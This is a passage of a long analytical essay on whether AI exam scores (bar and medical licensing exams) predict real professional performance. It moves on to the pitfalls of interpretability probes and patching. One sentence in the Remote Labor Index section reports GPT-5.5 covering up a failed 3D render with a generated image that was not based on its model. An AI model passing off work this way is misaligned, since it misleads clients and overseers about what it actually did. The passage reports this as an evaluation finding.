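Katz and Bommarito are law professors, and two of their co-authors came from Casetext, a legal AI company. For the multiple-choice part, they used a practice paper that the examiners had assembled from official questions in earlier exams. GPT-4 got 75.7 per cent right, compared with an average of 68 per cent for students. It beat the students' average in five of the seven subjects and fell below it in constitutional law and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). The researchers had the model rank the four options,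 and in torts it put the right one last about 15 per cent of the time.

The essays and practical tasks came from the July 2022 exam. Each essay question has several parts, and the researchers gave GPT-4 one part at a time, lightly reworded, because it answered in more detail that way. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, read the answers and agreed on a mark for each, using as a guide the "representative good answers" that states publish after an exam. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays, where 4 is usually a pass, and did about as well on the practical tasks. It scored 157 + 84 + 56 = 297 points in total, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. The version of ChatGPT available at the time scored 213.

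The marking of the essays is the weakest part of GPT-4's bar exam result. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compares it with the official procedure, in which trained graders follow a detailed guide for each question. To make sure they agree, the graders first mark the same 30 practice essays without knowing one another's scores. Katz and colleagues had no such guide or training, and they knew whose essays they were marking. States don't publish the scores of the "good answers", so it is hard to say what mark an equally good answer deserves.

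Katz and colleagues accept that they could not reproduce the official process. They say they marked conservatively, and that colleagues who saw a selection of the answers gave those answers the same or higher marks. Martínez agrees that the marks would have to be wildly wrong for the correct result to be a fail.

### Ninetieth percentile of whom?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers, a stronger claim than a pass. Martínez found that OpenAI's technical report gives sources for most of its other exam percentiles but not for this one. Katz and colleagues wrote in a footnote to the draft they released that month that GPT-4's score was approaching the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam.

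According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart came from the February 2019 Illinois exam. States hold the exam in February and July, and many February candidates failed the previous July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. Repeat candidates tend to score lower, so the same score earns a higher percentile in February. Martínez used OpenAI's figure of 298 points to work out where GPT-4 would rank in other groups of candidates.

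| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(Martínez's abstract gives 48th for the whole exam among those who passed. His main text gives 45th, and 48th is the value in his conversion table for a score of 300.)

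The last two rows are estimates, because the examiners don't publish how first-timers' scores are distributed. Martínez assumed a bell curve around the first-timers' average of 287.6 and inferred its width from the pass rate in New York. On this curve, about 62 of every 100 first-timers score below GPT-4, and about 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark. Of the 69 who passed, 62 − 31 = 31 scored below GPT-4, which puts it at about the 45th percentile of that group (31/69 ≈ 0.45). Every row uses the same GPT-4 answers and differs only in the group they are compared with.

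The figure of 15 per cent for the written part is probably too low. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored under 135 on that part, on the assumption that they had all failed the exam. But good multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays, so some of the lawyers he excluded wrote worse essays than GPT-4. He concedes that the assumption is implausible, but expects the errors in his estimates for the two parts to balance out.

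GPT-4's percentile also depends heavily on how two people marked its essays. Its written score was 140 out of 200. Martínez calculates that if fair marking had taken off nine points, GPT-4 would have come below the 5th percentile of those who passed. By the same method, a score ten points above 140 would have put it at about the 48th.

The prompt had a similar effect on the multiple-choice part. GPT-4 got 70.9 per cent right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5 per cent when the prompt included worked examples. Those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed.

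Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which, according to anecdotal evidence, had set law students back. Neither point addresses the people who retake the exam in February. If students did learn less during the pandemic, GPT-4 would rank higher against later candidates, but that is no reason to prefer February 2019 to a July exam from the same period. Martínez has the stronger argument, but it doesn't affect the paper's main finding, which was about GPT-4's score and the fact that it passed.

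The right comparison group depends on the purpose of the comparison. Martínez favours first-timers, or those who passed if the question is how GPT-4 compares with lawyers. But he told a New York State Bar Association course that candidates have little reason to aim higher than a pass. Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, reports that Martínez compared the exam with a military fitness test, where a recruit who has to run a mile in seven minutes may not train to run it faster. This weakens every percentile in the table, including the ones Martínez prefers, because a lawyer who scored 280 may have stopped studying when she felt sure of passing.

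### Problems from before and after September 2021

Soon after GPT-4's launch, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised two broader objections in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They suspected that some exam questions had been in GPT-4's training data, and they doubted that exams written for people were a sensible way to compare people with machines.

Their best evidence of memorisation comes from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions. Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the twenty problems, the chance of all ten being old problems would have been 1 in 184,756.

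Narayanan and Kapoor looked more closely at 2021 because recent "easy" problems might have been harder than older ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September of that year. The model regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September, but none from after 12 September. Competition organisers are very unlikely to have changed their standards that week. GPT-4 could also produce a link to the contest a problem came from when given only the problem's title, without internet access.

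OpenAI checked its exam questions for contamination by removing the spaces and symbols from each question, picking three 50-character passages at random, and searching the training data for exact copies. It also ran a check for Katz and colleagues on the bar exam questions and found none of them in the training data. If it used the same method, it could easily have missed a question reposted with different names and numbers.

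The bar exam is nevertheless a poor example of contamination. Its essays and practical tasks date from July 2022, ten months after the training data ended, but its multiple-choice questions came from older exams. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves were therefore only half right when they took it to be the one exam in OpenAI's list that used fresh questions. GPT-4 did much better on the multiple-choice questions, as it would if it had memorised some of them, but it may just have been worse at essays. It also did badly on other exams that involve writing, such as a school exam in English literature, where it came between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

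Narayanan and Kapoor regard memorisation as a matter of degree, so testing a model on new questions doesn't fully address their objection. Bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work. A model trained on thousands of old questions may therefore do well on a new one with much shallower reasoning than a person would need, but do badly when a client asks about a technology or court ruling too recent for anyone to have written about.

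Their second objection is that professional exams test too much knowledge and too little skill, because skill is harder to test in a standard format. Subject knowledge is also language models' greatest strength, so an exam that is slightly inaccurate for people may overstate a model's ability much more. They would prefer studies of professionals using AI in their work.

Oranje (2023), who directs assessment programmes at the organisation that writes the exam, was surprised that GPT-4 had not got a perfect score. He describes AI as a way of consulting a great deal of expertise at once, and asks why anyone with access to all the judicial expertise in the world would get a bar question wrong. Martínez similarly observes that GPT-4 effectively has the book open during a closed-book exam.

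The comparison with an open book is only partly right. A candidate with a textbook can copy the exact rule, whereas GPT-4 had no documents and had to reproduce the law from its weights. It got about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions wrong. Anyone who thinks GPT-4 merely retrieved its answers has to explain those mistakes as well as the right answers.

### What a pass is still worth

People who defend the result can point out that the bar exam is an imperfect test of people too. It covers general principles instead of the law of any particular state, its multiple-choice questions don't resemble a lawyer's daily work, and many candidates pay for courses in how to take the test. States still license people who pass, so it might seem unfair to dismiss a machine's pass because of the same faults.

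But the faults matter less when a person takes the exam, because the examiners have other reasons for confidence in her. She has been through law school, and people who can learn that much law can usually also follow a client's story. If we had to license lawyers on their exam scores alone, we would probably want a much better exam.

Results on new questions are stronger evidence against memorisation. On the German medical licensing exam, GPT-4 averaged 85 per cent over three exam papers, while students averaged 76 per cent. Its best result was 91 per cent, on the April 2022 paper, which was written after its training data ended. The students' average hardly changed between papers, so the April 2022 paper does not seem to have been easier. If GPT-4 had depended on remembering the actual questions, it should have done worse on that paper.

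The practical tasks in the bar exam give even better evidence. They are set in an invented jurisdiction, and candidates must use only the law in the materials, even where it differs from real law. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to rely on the real law it had learned, but it mostly kept to the materials. In a case about a marriage, GPT-4 correctly concluded that a court in the fictional state of Franklin could annul the marriage but had no power over property outside the state, while ChatGPT credited the court with powers it did not have. The task works a little like an experiment with altered questions, because a candidate who only repeats familiar law will get it wrong.

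These results show that GPT-4 had usable knowledge and could apply some of it to new facts. A student seeking help with contract law could expect it to answer 88 per cent of similar exam questions correctly. A client with a contract dispute is in a different position, because an exam question supplies the relevant facts and ends with a clear question, whereas the client may not know which facts matter or what to ask.

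### When every model passes

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and in later tests it comfortably passed other licensing exams. *Multiple Large Language Models’ Performance on the Chinese Medical Licensing Examination* reports that it scored above the pass mark of 360 on every year's exam from 2018 to 2024, with 432 points in 2024. Newer models have reached the ceiling of mathematics tests far harder than anything in a licensing exam, so it would be surprising if a leading model of 2026 failed the bar exam.

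Higher scores would settle the argument over percentiles. In Martínez's conversion table, a score of 370 is at the 99th percentile or higher in all four groups of test-takers, so it would no longer matter whether a model was compared with people retaking the exam.

Higher pass rates would not make the exam a better guide to competence, and might make it a worse one. In the invented table, 90 per cent of competent models and 60 per cent of incompetent ones passed. Suppose new models answer legal questions so well that 99 per cent of the competent ones and 97 per cent of the incompetent ones pass. The likelihood ratio would fall from 1.5 to 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, and an employer would learn almost nothing from a pass. Nobody knows the true percentages for today's models, because that would require first finding out which models can do a lawyer's job.

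## Whether exam scores carry over to professional work

An employer can find out whether a model can do a job by watching it work, without first settling what an exam measures. Researchers have done this, or something close to it, in medicine and in many office and freelance jobs. Their results range from dismal to clearly useful, even for a single model, GPT-4o.

A model that does well in an exam but badly at the work may lack an ability that its exam answers seemed to show, or the exam may leave out part of the job. The model and its user may also communicate badly, so that the model doesn't get the information it needs or the user doesn't take in its advice. Or the researchers may have tested a model that better ones have since replaced. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but each has a different remedy.

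### Ten medical scenarios, with and without a person in between

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment on whether language models help people decide what to do when they feel ill (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. These doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

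The researchers then gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two scenarios each, and asked what they would do and which conditions they had in mind. They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group that could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

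| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with a model, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with a model named one, then about 47 per cent of the control group did.

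When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, but in conversation with a participant they mentioned one in only 66 to 73 per cent of cases. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

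An even larger loss came afterwards, since only about half as many final answers as conversations included a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0 per cent of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, so their choices among the suggestions were not much better than random. The models' answers were also part of the problem. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

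Bean and colleagues also checked whether a model's exam scores predicted how well people did with its help. They took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions on which 60 per cent is roughly a pass. The models mostly passed, but their scores on the questions for a scenario were largely unrelated to how well people using them did on that scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions and its users scored under 20 per cent on the scenario.

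Tests in which a second language model played the patient did not reproduce the results with real people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did, and had trouble with different scenarios than people did.

This is good evidence that communication can cause a gap, because the researchers tested the same models on the same scenarios with and without a person in between. But even on their own, the models chose the right course of action only 56 per cent of the time on average. Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming conditions but the worst at deciding what to do about them, so an evaluator who ranked the models by their diagnoses would have picked the wrong one for deciding who needs an ambulance.

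The participants were paid £2.25 to pretend to be ill. Someone with a real headache would know more about it and probably try harder, though they might also be frightened. The control group was pretending too, so the pretending doesn't explain why a model gave people no advantage.

### Taking away the right answer

A gap can also arise because the exam score overstated the model's ability. In 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that a clinical expert then checked whether this was the only correct choice, and that 68 questions passed. A model that works out the diagnosis and can't find it on the list should choose the new option, while one that picks whatever best resembles its training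 data will tend to choose a wrong answer.

PCMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* explains that the researchers tested six models and asked all of them to write out their reasoning. One was DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason at length before answering. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports 6 errors out of 68 for DeepSeek, 18 for ChatGPT and 26 for Meta's Llama. The article doesn't make clear whether these are all the errors or only those that the change added, but either way DeepSeek's model coped much better than Meta's.

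Bedi and colleagues conclude that doctors should use such models only in a supporting role and always check their answers. That seems sensible, but the results count less against DeepSeek-R1 than against the other models. It apparently did not fail most of the questions, as a model that depended entirely on recognising the right option would have.

The new option itself may also cause part of the models' difficulty. A student who has sat many exams learns that "none of the others" is seldom right, and a model could learn the same thing from its training data. Researchers could measure this by giving doctors the same 68 questions. They could also add the new option to ordinary questions, where it is wrong, and see how often a model chooses it.

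The experiment helps show whether models have the ability that their exam scores suggest, but it is still an exam. Bedi's reason for running it had more to do with professional work. She told PsyPost, in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, that her team had put together 35 benchmarks based on real healthcare tasks, which 30 clinicians had verified. Most models struggled with administration and with supporting clinical decisions. Licensing exams barely cover administration, so passing one doesn't show whether a model can do that part of the job.

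### What happens before the diagnosis

Doctors have to decide what to ask a patient and which tests to run, but in a typical licensing question the examiner has already made those decisions. Marc Succi and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested language models on this part of the work in a study published on 13 April 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, they gave 21 models 29 standard cases one stage at a time, and medical students marked the answers at each stage against the MSD Manual, a reference work for doctors.

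Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time when it had all the relevant information. But the models did consistently badly at the earlier steps, especially at listing the diagnoses that were still possible.

How a model handles the early stages matters even if it ends with the right diagnosis, because a doctor orders tests for the conditions she has thought of. If she leaves the right condition off her list, she may never get the result that would have made the diagnosis easy. In the study, the models received the test results regardless of their earlier answers.

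This result is also uncertain, because the study used only 29 cases and a list of possible diagnoses can differ from the manual's without being bad. On the other hand, some models' scores may be too high, because the manual is freely available online and they may have trained on these cases. *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* lists GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro among the 21 models tested. The study is useful here mainly because these models are much newer than the ones in the Oxford experiment and still showed a gap between giving the right answer and working towards it.

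### The same model in Nairobi

GPT-4o, one of the models that failed to help people in the Oxford experiment, helped clinicians in Nairobi make fewer mistakes a few months later. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied its use by Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has had three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship.

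Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical records. Whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. If the model finds nothing wrong, a green tick appears. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that she has to read before going on, but she still makes the decision.

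At each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians access to the tool. The comparison covers nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. (The paper's abstract gives 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that there was a tool.

In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in relative terms. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per cent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 per cent. That would be a very worthwhile improvement for a clinic, although nearly half of the treatment plans still contained errors.

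During the first month the benefit was much smaller. Diagnostic errors were 6 per cent lower with the tool and treatment errors 4 per cent lower, and both differences could have been due to chance. Visits with the tool left a red alert unresolved almost as often as visits without it would have triggered one. So Penda made the tool faster and adjusted what set off an alert. It also appointed a keen user at each clinic to coach colleagues, and showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent.

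The model was GPT-4o throughout, so its exam scores can't explain the improvement. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, so the size of the change is uncertain, but its direction fits the Oxford results. Penda's software read the record directly, so it didn't depend on what someone chose to mention, and the person who received the advice was trained to judge it.

Training alone is not enough, however, for professionals to make full use of a model's abilities. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model by itself. They also cite a study in which AI help did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays, even though the AI alone did better than the radiologists.

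The panel of doctors in Korom and colleagues' study rated written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the gain may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The doctors agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis.

Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others. The study was too small to establish whether that difference is real. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take around 24,000 answers from each group, and Penda had fewer than 8,000 from each.

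### Work that fits in a file

The broadest test for other professions is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). People with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks. The full set has 1,320 from 44 occupations, each with a request and usually some files to work from. The product might be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing, and an expert needs seven hours on average to make it. Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's product with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

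Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the 220 tasks that the researchers graded in this way. The experts judged 47.6 per cent of its products to be as good as the human's or better. Anthropic makes that model, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have designed the test to favour its own models, whose scores had risen roughly linearly over time. These results date from October 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since. OpenAI now claims that its own model GPT-6 Astra is the state of the art in professional work.

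A good part of the score depended on presentation. Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 initially left black squares in more than half of its PDFs. When the researchers told it to check its work more thoroughly, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

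The tasks leave out much of daily professional work. A model gets one precise request and everything it needs to carry it out. It never has to talk to a colleague, use a company's own software or find out what the customer wants. Patwardhan and colleagues report that models do worse when the request contains less context.

Some of the experts had worked at large law firms such as White & Case, but a legal task in this format comes with a complete file and a clear request, just as the practical part of the bar exam does.

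### Projects that somebody paid for

Models have done far worse on the 240 freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which include animations, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, along with the client's brief and the finished work. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half of them took less than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

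In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or 6 projects out of 240. By July 2026, the rate was 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5.) Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists these scores without confidence intervals. A simple calculation for a sample of 240 projects gives a confidence interval of about 11 to 20 per cent for Fable 5.

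Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5 per cent. The three newest models also worked in a stronger harness, with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project and a second agent to criticise their work. The budget rose from $30 a project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center for AI Safety made these changes because it reasonably wanted to avoid understating what the models could do.

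The low scores are mainly evidence that the models lacked abilities the work required. Poor communication can't explain them, because each brief contains enough information to finish the project without talking to a client. In an early analysis of failures, 45.6 per cent of the failed projects were of poor quality, often at the level of a child or an amateur, and 35.7 per cent were incomplete (a project could fail in more than one way). When asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then covered up the failure by using an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model.

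Exams in law and medicine don't test skills such as animation, so their scores are weak evidence of how well an AI system would do the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Different tasks also partly explain the gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, whereas the Remote Labor Index includes much more design and video work. Its projects are also longer and have to satisfy an imagined client.

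When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took a person, the models did no worse on the long ones. They could finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at other work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. Examiners grade questions by how hard people find them, and this evidence suggests that is a poor guide to which professional tasks a model will fail.

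The index leaves out jobs that need direct contact with clients, such as tutoring, along with physical work and projects whose results take months to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026) review both benchmarks for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But they say the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

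### How much is due to old models

People usually respond to a discouraging result by saying that the models were old. That is a fair response to the Remote Labor Index's first scores, since better models in a better harness scored six times as high within a year. It probably applies to Bedi's altered questions too, because all six models are well behind current ones and a model trained to reason already made far fewer mistakes than Llama.

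The objection that the models were old is weaker for the Oxford experiment. Its models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones would know more medicine. But lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem, at least in naming conditions, because the models working alone already did that 95 per cent of the time. A newer model would help if it asked better questions and gave clearer advice. Developers may well have made progress on that, but a higher score on a licensing exam would not show it. The age of GPT-4o also cannot explain why it was useful in Nairobi but not to the British public.

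### What a predictive test would have to show

Exam scores and performance at work have both gone up across many generations of models, so an exam score is some guide to how well a model will work. Someone choosing between a model that fails the medical licensing exam and one that passes should choose the one that passes. But the scores are less useful for choosing among models that all pass.

Statisticians call this restriction of range. Suppose the correlation between exam scores and work is *r* across all models, and that the scores of those that pass are only a fraction *u* as spread out. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation among the models that pass is

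*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If *r* were 0.8 and *u* were 0.2, to take invented values, *r*′ would be about 0.26. An exam that predicts work very well across all models would then help little in choosing among the good ones. This may be partly why MedQA scores predicted so little in Bean and colleagues' study, since their three models mostly passed. Their result therefore doesn't prove that exam scores never predict anything.

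GPT-4o has the same exam score in Oxford and Nairobi, so no exam score could have predicted the different outcomes there. A predictive test would have to include the people who will use the model and the software they will use, or at least show that its results hold when these change. Simulated patients are cheap and might make this possible, but they would have to match real patients much more closely than they did in the Oxford experiment.

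The test would also need a record of successful predictions. Evaluators would have to publish scores for a good number of models and state how well they expect each one to perform at work before measuring its performance. With only three models, even a correlation of 0.99 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, while with 20 models a correlation above about 0.44 would be. The scores should also predict performance better than a simpler rule, such as assuming that the newest model is the best, because otherwise the release date would be at least as useful.

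Most buyers need more than a correct ranking of models. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. It still ranked newer models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it passed 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's projects, while people passed 8.33 per cent. A client using the judge to choose between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would have picked the better model, Opus 4.8, but more than half of the work the judge approved would have been unacceptable.

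## How reliable readings of a model's internals are

The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index agreed with people about older models' work but passed far too much of a newer model's. Tools for reading activations can mislead in similar ways, and their errors are harder to notice because nobody knows the right reading in advance. One way to check such a tool is to use it where there is nothing to find, but researchers who tried this often got apparent findings anyway.

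### When the probe does the learning

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked what a probe's high accuracy shows. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probes got about 97 per cent right. But a probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, so even if the activations only identify the word, the probe can memorise that "the" is a determiner and "cat" is a noun. Its high accuracy would then be weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

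To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always count as a past-tense verb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
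|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, identifying which other word each word depends on, a probe of this size did slightly better on the control (93.0 per cent) than on the real task (92.3). Such a probe could have scored well even if ELMo had no information about grammar, but these results don't show that it has none.

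Selectivity can also change which layer of a model appears to represent parts of speech better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because words are easier to identify from it.

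Other researchers accepted the need for controls but criticised this one. The real tag of "love" depends on whether the sentence uses it as a noun or a verb, while its control tag never changes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that pure memorisation is therefore the best way to solve the control task, which makes the task quite unlike real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), researchers tested their own probe, which scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe they tried, although their other tests had suggested the opposite. They came to doubt that only the probe can be responsible for success on a random task.

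A control works best when researchers design it around a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes were trained to predict whether patching in a given state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The main probes therefore used information beyond position, though some other shortcut could still have helped them.

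### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions. A scanner measures thousands of places. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 10,000 places will produce about 500 false alarms. The researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction for this problem.

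*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results with neural networks. The researchers replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations still correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple probe predicted this better than guessing. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the correlations, as it did the apparent brain activity in the dead salmon. It doesn't solve the problem with probes, because they can perform better on random networks than chance would explain.

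The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on 100 random versions of BERT and calculated

*p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (100 + 1)

If no random version matches the trained one, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them.

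A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so "dreadful" and "delightful" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The network didn't have to learn anything for its activations to contain this information, so it is a mistake to treat the probe's whole score as evidence of what the model has learned.

A test on geography gave a more encouraging result. In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from language models' activations. The researchers repeated this with a small model, Pythia-160M, and found that its embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any layer processes them, already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. Trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers they did clearly better than the random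 ones. So the model does build up a representation of where places are, but much of what a probe finds is already in the embeddings.

Such comparisons take little compute because researchers don't have to retrain the model. Even with only 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, which is below the customary threshold of 0.05. Papers that report a probe's accuracy should therefore almost always include one.

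### Readable but unused

Even when a probe passes both checks, only an intervention can show that the model uses the information. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, gives an example with addition.

Suppose a researcher thinks a model adds by carrying the 1, and that she has found the activations that hold the carry. She gives the model 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and 30 + 47, which doesn't. Then she runs 17 + 25 again, but replaces those activations with the ones from 30 + 47. If she is right, the model should lose the carry and answer 32 instead of 42. She repeats this with many pairs of sums and counts how often the model gives the answer her hypothesis predicts.

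This is a much stronger test than a probe because her hypothesis could easily fail. Llama 3.1 8B got 95 per cent of additions right, but even with the best methods its answers matched the predictions only 52 per cent of the time, averaged over its layers. Mueller and colleagues saw only faint signs of success for Llama and none for Gemma 2, a smaller model. Perhaps neither model had a carry to find, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-path addition, though this is a guess because Haiku is a different model. A probe for the carry might well still have succeeded in all three, since the last digits are enough to work out whether to carry.

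Interventions can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching may switch on a pathway the model doesn't normally use. As an invented example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (*a*, *b*). The number *a* is −1 when the prompt is about Oakland and 1 when it is about Dallas, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use *b*, and the model would answer "Austin" if *b* were 1, but *b* is 0 for every ordinary prompt.

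Now a researcher looks for a single direction that distinguishes the two cities and settles on the sum *a* + *b*, which is −1 for Oakland and 1 for Dallas. To patch Dallas into the Oakland run, she raises the sum from −1 to 1 by adding 1 to each number:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The model outputs "Austin", and she concludes that it uses this direction to represent the city. But *a* has no effect on the answer, and *b* never normally changes. Copying over the whole activation from the Dallas run, (1, 0), would not have changed the answer, so that test is worth running too.

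McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they disabled part of a language model, other parts sometimes made up for the loss. They called this the hydra effect. A researcher who disables a component and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the model wasn't using it.

### Forty-five thousand explanations

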